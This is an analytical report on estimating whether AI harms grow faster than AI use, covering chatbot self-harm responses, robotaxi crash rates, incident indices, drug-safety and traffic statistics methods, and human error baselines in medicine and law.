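Mengesha and colleagues estimate total harm and total exposure in two consecutive periods to see which grew faster, rather than calculating an exact harm rate. In their method, the analyst first writes a question that specifies a subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe (SORT). For driverless cars, the subject is automated vehicles, the opportunity is a million miles on US public roads, the risk event is an incident involving injury or property damage, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

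An analyst may need several attempts to write the question. A search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help will find few exact matches in the incident databases and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or teenagers who survived. If partial matches far outnumber exact ones, Mengesha and colleagues take that as a sign that the question is too narrow.

The analyst then grades the evidence for harm and for exposure separately.

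| Tier | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|
| 1 | A direct count by an authoritative source, such as crash reports filed with a regulator |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | No estimate, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

Confidence in the result matches the weaker of the two grades. Declining to estimate a rate is also a finding, because it shows which data nobody has published.

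Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the change in harm per exposure. The label depends on two directions of change:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

The labels are easy to misread. If harm doubles while exposure triples, the label is still "mitigating" even though twice as many people get hurt. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a label doesn't show the scale of the harm and that readers should always look at the estimates behind it.

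### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is how chatbots respond when US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Nobody publishes the number of these conversations or of harmful replies, so the researchers combined partial sources (tier 2).

They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and counted the roughly 18% who are in the United States. To estimate users of all chatbots, they divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%. This gave an estimated 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end. They then assumed that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation each week, which comes to 51,000 conversations a week in January 2024, or about 221,000 that month. The monthly estimates add up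 to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

OpenAI estimated in its post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) that each week about 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT give clear signs in their chats that they may be planning or intending suicide. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

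The weekly figure of 0.15% only partly answers the question. It counts people, not conversations, so someone who returns to the subject every night counts once a week. It also includes only people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which many people who seek support over suicidal thoughts won't show. Because it covers a single week, the yearly share is unknown. If the same people appeared every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15% of users, but if different people appeared each week, it could approach 7.8%.

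The software that finds these conversations also makes mistakes. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 1,000 in a million users have such conversations, a detector that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users will flag another 999 people. The estimated rate would be 0.19% instead of 0.1%, and more than half of the people flagged would be false positives.

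OpenAI published this share for its own product at a single point in time. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to two whole years and to every other chatbot, including Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers. They note that most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers and that a separate analysis of such platforms might give different results. The share may also have changed over time. In a December 2025 survey, 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information, twice as many as a year earlier. If the share of users who bring up suicide had also doubled, exposure would have grown sixfold between 2024 and 2025 instead of threefold.

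Finally, the 0.15% doesn't measure how ChatGPT replied or whether anybody came to harm. The harm estimate needed another input.

### Where the falling rate comes from

To estimate harm, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the number of conversations by the share of replies that fall short of OpenAI's standards, which they estimated from the company's published test results. They put this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, when GPT-5 was new, and 8% after an October update. The table splits their 2025 total by assuming that user numbers grew linearly from about 75 million in January.

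| Period | Conversations (millions) | Assumed share with an undesired reply | Undesired conversations (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| January to July 2025 | 5.5 | 60% | 3.3 |
| August and September 2025 | 2.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
| October to December 2025 | 4.4 | 8% | 0.4 |

The three parts of 2025 total about 4 million undesired conversations out of 12 million, or 33%. Harm grew about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell from 60% to 33%.

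The fall from 60% to 33% is already in the calculation's inputs. Harm here is exposure multiplied by the undesired share, so dividing harm by exposure gives back the undesired share. If the true weekly figure were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, both yearly totals would double and the rate would fall by the same amount. The user numbers affect the rate only by determining how much weight each part of 2025 gets. The rest depends on three percentages from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

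OpenAI built those tests from examples that were likely to draw bad replies, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card Sensitive Conversations* says the company built such tests around cases its models were not yet handling ideally. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) described undesired replies in real use as having "extremely low prevalence". The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably far too high.

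A test that exaggerates failures a hundredfold would still give the right trend if it did so equally for every model. There is little reason to expect that, and the November document gives an example where it didn't happen. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on the mental health test, worse than the 94.4% of the model it replaced. In early measurements on live users it appeared slightly better than that model, though OpenAI had low statistical confidence in the result.

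The size of the improvement also depends on the test:

- On the October post's test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, GPT-5's score rose from 77% to 91%, which matches the assumed fall in undesired replies from about 20% to 8%.
- On the November document's test for self-harm intent, the August and October versions of the model had the same score, 89.3%.
- Clinicians who compared replies to 630 hard conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the older model behind the 60% figure. The assumed fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%.

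The clinicians' result would put the updated model's undesired share at about 29%. If that share applied from August onwards, the rate for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%. OpenAI estimates that undesired replies on self-harm fell by 65% in real traffic after the August version, which supports the last step in the calculation. It published no measurement from real use for the much larger step from 60% to 20%. The replies probably improved between 2024 and late 2025, since the clinicians' ratings and the traffic data both indicate improvement, but the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI produced all of this evidence, and its clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

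Comparing whole years also hides changes within them. On the same assumptions, monthly undesired conversations rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to 650,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 by December. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that absolute harm is increasing, and the yearly totals do rise, but they acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike and reversal within a period.

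### What the 59% means

Mengesha and colleagues gave their verdict of "mitigating" a weight of 59%, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". To get these weights, they ran a simulation that assumed, with 95% confidence, that each harm estimate was within a factor of two of the true value and each exposure estimate within a factor of 1.5. The simulation drew random values within those margins many times and counted how often each label came up, treating any change of less than about 5% as no change.

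The 59% is the weight the method gives to "mitigating", not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. With those margins, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. The method subtracts the second figure from the first, so that an even split would give neither "mitigating" nor "escalating" any weight. It then divides the resulting 68% between those two labels in the original proportions, giving about 59% and 10%, and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable".

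The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm figures were calculated from the exposure figures. As a result, an error in the number of users adds noise to the rate when it should cancel out. The most important error is the gap between OpenAI's tests and real conversations, which the simulation accounts for only through the factor of two, the analysts' rough judgement.

### Cases with better and worse data

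Driverless cars have much better data, and Mengesha and colleagues put a 91% weight on "mitigating" for them. Incident reports to the US road-safety regulator rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the researchers' estimate of miles driven rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 incidents per million miles.

This result depends on an estimate of the industry's total mileage in 2025, calculated by dividing Waymo's miles by its assumed share of all miles. That share was the average of 49%, Waymo's share of miles in an earlier industry estimate, and 68%, its share of crash reports. Using the share of crash reports assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors, which is part of what a crash rate is supposed to find out. With 49% alone the 2025 rate would be about 4.4, and with 68% alone about 7.5, so the rate still falls in both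 cases.

The crash count, which is the numerator, is a bigger worry, although it was graded as tier 1. The regulator relaxed its reporting rules for minor crashes in June 2025, halfway through the second period, so some of the fall in the crash rate may be due to companies no longer having to report certain crashes.

Three other cases ended as unclassifiable:

| Case | What the harm data show | What is missing |
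|---|---|---|
| Data breaches at large financial firms from AI-enabled attacks | Recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300 | A count of attacks, including failed ones |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors | Two documented cases a year in a civil liberties group's list; 15 to 71 people in the AI Incident Database for 2024 | A count of arrests or searches by state and local police that used the technology |
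| Investment scams using deepfakes | US complaints about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, of which about 4,400 mentioned AI in 2025 | A count of scam attempts, and of AI-related complaints in 2024 |

In the breach data, 87% and then 96% of recorded incidents at large firms were successful breaches. Mengesha and colleagues think firms mostly handle failed attacks internally, so outside investigators never hear of them. Dividing breaches by recorded incidents would suggest that attackers almost always succeed.

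For facial recognition, the only exposure series was the share of cities whose police use it, last measured at 20% in 2020 and extrapolated after that. This measure treats a city that runs one search a month the same as one that runs a thousand. For the scams, the database entries for 2025 could represent anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or a consumer bureau, so official complaints also miss most cases.

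The two labelled cases are those where a company or regulator had published figures on failures. The framework can organise such figures but not replace them.

### The incident-to-usage index

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues asked the much broader question of whether harmful incidents are growing faster than the use of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). They answered it with a ratio of two indices, each set to 1 in 2023.

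The incident index averages four series: entries on generative AI in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's disclosures about harmful content, Anthropic's disclosures about banned accounts and child-abuse material, and lawsuits involving frontier AI. By 2025 it had reached 3.77. The usage index, built from users, messages, tokens and business spending, had reached 19.26. Dividing the incident index by the usage index gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use appeared to have fallen by 80%.

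To test this, Trout and colleagues removed one series at a time and recalculated. The 2025 ratio fell every time, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. When they removed two series at a time, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only the two companies' disclosures. The incident index then reached 145.8 instead of 3.77, and the ratio rose sharply. They attribute this partly to missing data for 2023, which is plausible because a very small starting value exaggerates later growth. Still, the finding that the ratio fell depends on including at least one of the two public series.

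Missing data may affect the main result too. Removing the AI Incident Database raises the incident index from 3.77 to 5.94, an increase of 58%. But if the index were a plain average of four positive numbers, as described, removing one could raise it by at most a third, to 5.03. The usage index has a similar discrepancy. Both probably result from how series with no 2023 values were treated. If so, the size of the fall depends partly on how gaps in the data were handled.

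Removing series one by one can show that no single source drives the result, but it can't reveal a bias that several sources share, such as a fall in the share of events reported. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting in the AI Incident Database far outweighs the extra attention AI now gets from journalists. If the reporting share across the whole index halved each year, it would be a quarter of its 2023 level after two years. The true rate would then be 0.196 / 0.25, or 78% of its 2023 level, a fall of 22% rather than 80%. If the reporting share dropped below 19.6% of its 2023 level, the true rate would have risen.

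The incident index also adds together different kinds of events. A database entry usually describes an alleged harm. A banned account may be a harm that the company prevented, so the index can rise because safeguards work better. The search terms used to select lawsuits included the names of AI training data sets, which brings in copyright cases. A newspaper that sues over the use of its articles in training is objecting to how the company built its model. That complaint doesn't become more likely each time somebody uses the chatbot, so dividing these lawsuits by usage makes little sense.

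Some of the ratios also divide incidents by the wrong kind of exposure. In one comparison, incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of their starting level. But most of the incidents counted involve consumers, and a company's spending on AI for its accounts department does not expose teenagers to harm in a chat app.

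Trout and colleagues disclose most of these weaknesses. They call the construct validity of the incident index weak, meaning it may not measure what its name suggests, and describe the result as directional. Some of their choices also work against their conclusion. For example, they excluded OpenAI's mass deletion of shared links in 2024, which made up over 80% of the company's own moderation actions that year. Including it would have raised OpenAI's 2024 figure and made the growth to 2025 look smaller.

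Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the AI insurance business that carried out the analysis. The company has a commercial interest in persuading insurers and customers that AI risk is insurable, and the report presents the falling ratio as good news for insurability. According to the report, the worst incidents are also getting more expensive, which helps to sell insurance too. Its many co-authors include staff of insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, but those other than Trout don't necessarily endorse every claim.

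An insurer could care more about the growing size of the worst losses than about the ratio. If incidents per use fell by 80% and the average loss per incident rose tenfold, the loss per use would double. The index would still show an 80% improvement because it gives every incident the same weight.

The data support the claim that use grew faster than recorded incidents between 2023 and 2025. They are weak evidence that each use became safer, and they provide no evidence about the absolute risk per use.

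### Comparing some reports with others

Drug regulators have a similar problem. They receive reports of suspected side effects, but the reports don't come with a count of how many people took each drug. One answer is disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of reports about one drug with the mix for all other drugs. The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio. In an invented database of 101,000 reports, some concern a drug called A:

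| | Liver injury | Any other event |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 40 | 960 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 |

The odds that a report about drug A concerns the liver are 40 to 960, and for other drugs they are 1,000 to 99,000. The reporting odds ratio divides the first by the second:

reporting odds ratio = (40 / 960) / (1,000 / 99,000) ≈ 4.1

Liver injury is about four times as common in reports on drug A as in reports on other drugs. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm, calculated from the four counts, is √(1/40 + 1/960 + 1/1,000 + 1/99,000), or about 0.16, which gives a 95% interval of 3.0 to 5.7. Analysts commonly treat a drug as worth investigating if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least a few cases.

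The method needs no denominator because exposure scales both cells in a row by the same factor. If twice as many patients took drug A, it would have about 80 liver reports and 1,920 others, and the ratio would still be 4.1. The ratio also stays the same if doctors report twice as many of drug A's side effects of every kind. A reporting bias distorts the ratio only if it is specific to one drug and one event, as when a newspaper story about drug A and the liver prompts doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored.

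The ratio can't show how common liver injury is among patients, or even which of two drugs is more dangerous. A drug that caused ten times as many side effects of every kind as other drugs would have a ratio of about 1 for each of them. Reports of one side effect can also mask another. If drug A began causing rashes and 3,000 of them were reported, its ratio for liver injury would become (40 / 3,960) / (1,000 / 99,000), which is exactly 1. The warning would disappear even though the drug had caused just as many liver injuries.

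An analyst could apply the same table to AI incidents, with chatbots in place of drugs. Suppose a database holds 60 entries on one chatbot, 12 of them about self-harm, and 900 on all other chatbots, 30 of them about self-harm. The ratio is (12 / 48) / (30 / 870), or about 7.3. That would be a good reason to investigate the chatbot, but it would not show that its users are at greater risk than users of other chatbots, because it may simply generate few complaints about anything else. News-based catalogues are also a poor fit, because the method needs routine reports for comparison and journalists rarely write about routine failures. Publicity is also specific to one product and one harm, since a lawsuit over one death encourages reporters to look for others involving the same chatbot.

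### Using blameless drivers to measure traffic

Road-safety researchers have another method for when they lack mileage for a group of drivers, called quasi-induced exposure, which estimates exposure from crash records. It assumes that when two cars collide and only one driver is at fault, the other driver is a random draw from the traffic. If so, a group that makes up 10% of the blameless drivers does about 10% of the driving.

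Suppose one driver is at fault in each of 10,000 two-car crashes. Drivers under 25 are at fault in 2,500 and blameless in 1,000, a ratio of 2.5. Other drivers are at fault in 7,500 and blameless in 9,000, a ratio of 0.83. Young drivers therefore cause such crashes at about three times the rate of other drivers for the same amount of driving. The calculation uses the blameless counts in place of miles driven.

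This method could in principle estimate exposure for robotaxi companies that don't publish their mileage, since the number of times other drivers hit their cars should reflect how much they drive. But it assumes that all drivers are equally good at avoiding crashes that others cause. In Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes, its software avoided 82% of those that another driver had started. A fleet that good would rarely appear among the drivers not at fault, so the method would underestimate its exposure.

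The error could be large. Suppose robotaxis do 10% of the driving in a city, avoid four-fifths of the crashes that other drivers' mistakes would otherwise have caused, and are at fault in 1% of all two-car crashes. They would make up only 2.2% of the blameless drivers in those crashes, so the method would estimate that they cause crashes at 0.46 times the rate of other drivers, when the true figure is 0.09. A fleet that brakes unexpectedly and gets hit from behind would have the opposite error, because the method would overestimate its exposure and underestimate its fault rate.

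The method also ignores single-vehicle crashes and depends on someone assigning blame fairly. It measures how often a group causes crashes compared with other groups, not how often crashes happen.

Quasi-induced exposure, which uses the not-at-fault drivers in crashes as a sample of everyone on the road, is hard to extend to other uses of AI. Most AI failures, such as an error in a legal brief, involve no blameless second party picked at random. The closest equivalent would be an event that rises in proportion to use but is unrelated to safety. If one chatbot drew 4,000 billing complaints and 20 about self-harm, and another drew 1,000 and 10, the first would have half as many self-harm complaints per billing complaint. This comparison assumes that billing complaints reflect use. A company with a confusing subscription page would draw more of them and look safer than it is.

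### Testing whether one group complains too often

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using individual reports to detect whether an AI system harms one group more than others. The test compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of the people who use or are subject to the system. If a group makes up 20% of a lender's applicants but files 35% of the complaints, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

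Over-representation can come from more harm or from a greater readiness to complain. The two multiply:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the average for everyone. Relative reporting is the group's number of complaints per harm, also divided by the average. Multiplying the two gives the group's relative complaint rate, which here is 1.75. If the analyst assumes that relative reporting is at most 1.25, relative risk must be at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4, which means the group's harm rate is at least 40% above average. But if the group might complain twice as readily as average, the bound drops to 0.875, and the complaints no longer show that its harm rate is above average.

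Under-reporting hides harm. A group that suffers twice the average harm but complains half as often per harm has an over-representation ratio of 1, so the test would miss it. People who don't know that software turned them down can't complain about it.

Dai and colleagues also show how to estimate a group's actual harm rate from complaints, given assumptions about how often people with and without a real grievance report. In their example, the group is over-represented among complaints by a factor of 1.5, its harmed members report at twice the average rate for the whole population, and its unharmed members report at the average rate. The formula gives a harm rate of at least (1.5 − 1) / (2 − 1), or 50%. If harmed members instead reported at 100 times the average rate, which is plausible for a rare harm, the same complaints would give 0.5 / 99, or about 0.5%. The result depends almost entirely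 on the assumptions, so the method is far better at comparing groups than at measuring a rate.

The main advantage of Dai and colleagues' method is speed. Complaints arrive one at a time, and an analyst who ran an ordinary significance test after each one would eventually get a false alarm. They raise the threshold to allow for the repeated checks and the number of groups. In their experiments, this held the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group to 10%.

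They tried it on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 overlapping groups by age and sex and looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, depending on the version, which would have been between 22 February and 28 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 to 530 reports, in May, when regulators authorised the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds.

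The researchers already knew which side effect to look for and in which groups, so the experiment shows how fast the test can confirm a suspicion, but not how well it finds an unknown problem. In early 2021, a surveillance team would have had to decide to look for myocarditis. The test would also take longer to flag small groups. By the paper's bound for one version of the test, a group with 2% of users might need up to 100 times as many reports as a group with 20%, even if each group's share of reports were twice its share of users.

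The vaccine case also had a good reference population. Government surveys recorded how many people of each age and each sex had been vaccinated, and the researchers multiplied the share in an age group by the share of one sex to estimate, for example, the share who were young men. The test requires the makeup of the exposed group by traits such as age and sex, but not its total size. A lender or a large employer could supply that from its application records. A chatbot company may not know its users' age or sex, and shared accounts would make its figures less accurate.

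The test also needs complaints about a single system from the people it affected. Dai and colleagues exclude news-based catalogues such as the AI Incident Database, so somebody would have to build a new reporting channel for each system. Even then, the test would reveal only harm that falls unequally across groups. If a lending program wrongly refused a third of applicants in every group, each group would have its expected share of complaints and the test would detect no problem.

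These methods can compare AI with people only if one reporting channel receives both kinds of error, as a hospital's incident system might. Suppose staff file 100 reports about work done with AI, 30 of them about wrong doses, and 2,000 about work done without it, 200 of them about wrong doses. The reporting odds ratio is (30 / 70) / (200 / 1,800), or about 3.9. The hospital would have reason to check the doses that its software suggests, but it couldn't tell whether patients are safer with the software without knowing how many doses the staff and the software each handled.

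## Finding a human baseline for knowledge work

To find out whether dosing software makes patients safer, a hospital would also need to know how often its staff get doses wrong without it, which few hospitals know. Professional mistakes are mostly discovered when someone is hurt and complains, but a human baseline also has to include mistakes that led to no complaint.

Human errors are at least as hard to count outside medicine. When a lawyer overlooks a useful precedent and loses, the client may think the case was weak anyway. Clients can also mistake a financial adviser's poor recommendation for bad luck. Software teams keep lists of bugs, but the lists include only the bugs that somebody has found.

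### How often doctors get a diagnosis wrong

Estimates of diagnostic error still differ widely after decades of research. *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors* gives an often-quoted US figure that about 5% of adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* applies error rates of 5% to 20% to 1.3 billion health care visits, which gives 65 million to 260 million errors a year. At 5%, the two totals differ more than fivefold because the first counts a share of adults and the second a share of visits.

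The table adds some other estimates.

| What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| US adults with a diagnostic error in outpatient care, per year | 5%, or 12 million |
| US health care visits with a diagnostic error, per year | 5% to 20%, or 65 million to 260 million |
| US emergency patients with a wrong diagnosis, per year | 7.4 million |
| Hospital inpatients with a diagnostic error | 5% to 23% |
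| Primary care diagnoses that are wrong | up to 15% |
| Primary care diagnoses that lead to harm | 0.1% |

According to *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, a US government agency extrapolated the emergency figure from four small studies, none of them in the US. The inpatient range appears in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, which notes that earlier studies mostly examined high-risk groups, such as patients in intensive care or those who had died in hospital. The last two rows, from *Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice*, differ 150-fold because one counts errors and the other counts only those that did harm.

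Suppose an AI system gets 8% of primary care diagnoses wrong. If doctors get 15% wrong, the system's rate ratio is 0.53 and it looks almost twice as safe as they are. If doctors get 5% wrong, the ratio is 1.6. Mistakenly comparing all the system's errors with only the 0.1% of doctors' diagnoses that cause harm would make it look 80 times as dangerous.

Part of the spread is real, because some conditions are much harder to recognise than others. Doctors miss about 2% of heart attacks but 62% of spinal abscesses. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* puts the error rate at 2% to 5% in fields where doctors read images, such as radiology, and at up to 15% in others, such as family medicine. A single average for doctors is therefore a poor baseline for any particular job that software might take over.

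Definitions account for more of the spread. The US National Academy of Medicine counts a failure to establish an "accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)", or to communicate it to the patient, as a diagnostic error. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* counts only missed opportunities to make the right diagnosis from the evidence available. Missing a heart attack whose symptoms no doctor would have recognised could be an error under the first definition but would not be under the second. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, a Swiss study, instead measures how often the emergency department's assessment differed from the diagnosis at discharge, because the team found "diagnostic error" too hard to define.

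Researchers also use different sources to find errors. *Factors and impact of physicians' diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* lists seven, including malpractice claims, autopsies, case reviews and hospital incident reports. Each captures a different share of errors. Autopsies cover only people who died, and claims cover only people who suspected a mistake and pursued it.

Data from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, show how much the human baseline depends on its source. Staff there can file a report whenever they have a safety concern. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) found 12 such reports over ten weeks and nearly 40,000 visits, or about one in 3,300 visits. Physicians also reviewed the notes from a random sample of visits for the study, and the published results imply that clinicians working without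 AI made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. The reports cover harm and near misses, while the physicians marked any clinically meaningful error, so the figures should differ. But comparing an AI system's errors, as counted by reviewers, with a human baseline taken from incident reports would make the system look more than a thousand times worse than people, even if it made as many mistakes as they did.

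### What matching requires

A human baseline can easily mislead if the people and the AI did different work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged code changes from AI agents faster on average than changes from people. It suggests one explanation is that the agents' changes were more limited in scope and so easier to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, compared code changes by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for their size. At the company they studied, changes labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review. The two studies cover different projects, so comparing similar changes may not fully explain why their results point in opposite directions.

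The people and the system also need the same information. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and ask more questions, but loses that advantage in a test that gives both the doctor and a chatbot a written summary. Whoever wrote the summary has already done part of the diagnosis by deciding what to include. The result therefore applies to answering written cases, which may differ from seeing patients.

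The baseline also has to account for checks by colleagues. Suppose junior lawyers make a serious error in 10% of contracts, and a senior lawyer catches 70% of those errors before the client sees them, so the firm's recorded error rate is 3%. A program with a 5% error rate makes fewer errors than the juniors, but more than the firm records after review. If the firm sends out the program's contracts without review, the program's 5% should be compared with the firm's 3%. If the senior lawyer reviews the program's contracts and catches the same share of errors, the program's rate falls to 1.5%, and that is the rate to compare with 3%.

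Finally, someone has to judge both sides by the same standard, and professional judges often disagree. In the Nairobi study, two physicians rated some of the same visits. Their agreement on whether the diagnosis contained an error had a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With errors in about a third of visits, that means they agreed 66% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. When one physician saw an error, the other saw one about half the time.

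Unreliable judges can hide a real difference even if they treat both sides equally. Suppose people make errors in 10% of cases and an AI system in 5%, a true rate ratio of 0.5. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors but also mark 15% of sound decisions as errors. They record:

- for people, 0.8 × 10% + 0.15 × 90% = 21.5%
- for the system, 0.8 × 5% + 0.15 × 95% = 18.25%

The recorded ratio is 0.85. Hiding from the reviewers which decisions came from the system prevents favouritism, but it doesn't correct this.

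### An average worker, an expert or no help

The choice of comparison group can decide the result, as with average and sober drivers. A hypothetical chatbot might give harmful advice in response to 8 of every 100 questions about tenancy law.

| Human baseline | Harmful outcomes per 100 questions | Chatbot's rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Average adviser | 10 | 0.8 |
| Specialist lawyer | 4 | 2.0 |
| Tenant with no help | 25 | 0.32 |

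The right row depends on what each tenant would have done without the chatbot. The second row applies to a law firm that replaces its specialists with the chatbot, and the third applies to a tenant who can't afford any adviser. A company might use the first row to advertise its chatbot as "safer than a lawyer", but that comparison isn't useful to a specialist's clients.

Guidance on human baselines in AI testing mainly covers what developers should disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological abilities. It asks developers to state how many people took the human version of the test, how they performed, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers may have to justify summarising the human scores differently from the model's, for example by using the best score instead of the mean. If there was no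 human test, they should explain why, offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models, and justify the comparison.

The same disclosures would improve most claims about AI in medicine or law, but they wouldn't make a comparison fair, since a developer could report every detail of a badly matched comparison.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers can create a baseline by randomly assigning similar cases to people working with or without AI. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast screening. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read this way or with AI support.

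In the AI group, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings after a mammogram appeared clear. This outcome suits a comparison well because a doctor diagnoses the cancer later and nobody has to decide whether a radiologist made a mistake.

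Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results in January.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

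The rate ratio for interval cancers is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Under the trial's plan, AI support would count as "non-inferior" to double reading if the results ruled out a rate more than 20% higher. It narrowly met that test, since the upper limit is 18% higher. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI support is not much worse than double reading, but it doesn't show that AI support is better. The counts were 82 and 93, a difference of 11, and chance typically moves the difference by about 13 (the square root of the counts' sum). The 12% cut in AusDoc's headline is the best single estimate, but it could easily be noise.

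Sensitivity did rise by more than chance would readily explain, but the rise is hard to interpret. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those plus the interval cancers, which appear between screenings. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, which matches the 29% increase in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Screening with AI support found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, a 35% reduction, there would be only about 33 fewer.

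So at least half of the additional cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may spare some women harsher treatment later, but others may be harmed by treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Both count as successes when sensitivity is calculated, and only results from later screening rounds could help tell them apart.

The trial compared two ways of organising radiologists, and a radiologist read every scan in both, so it gives no harm rate for the software alone. Lund University reports that AI support cut the reading work by 44%, which means about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2. For nearly nine in ten women, the software replaced the second radiologist. In a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the human baseline would be different, and the result might be too.

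The results also came out more than three years after the last woman joined, and they describe the software that the trial used.

### An AI consultation tool in Nairobi

At Penda Health's clinics, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. In 2025, Penda gave some of its officers AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads the notes as an officer types them. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but makes the final decision.

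Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the officers in each clinic, and Korom and colleagues compared them with the rest. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main seven-week period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

The physicians could judge only what the officers wrote down, and the tool encouraged fuller notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better record-keeping. But the disagreement between raters could have made a real improvement look smaller. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

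When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. The difference could have been due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to errors. Of the patients physicians judged to have received the wrong medicines, 7.9% later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been satisfied when they got the medicines they expected.

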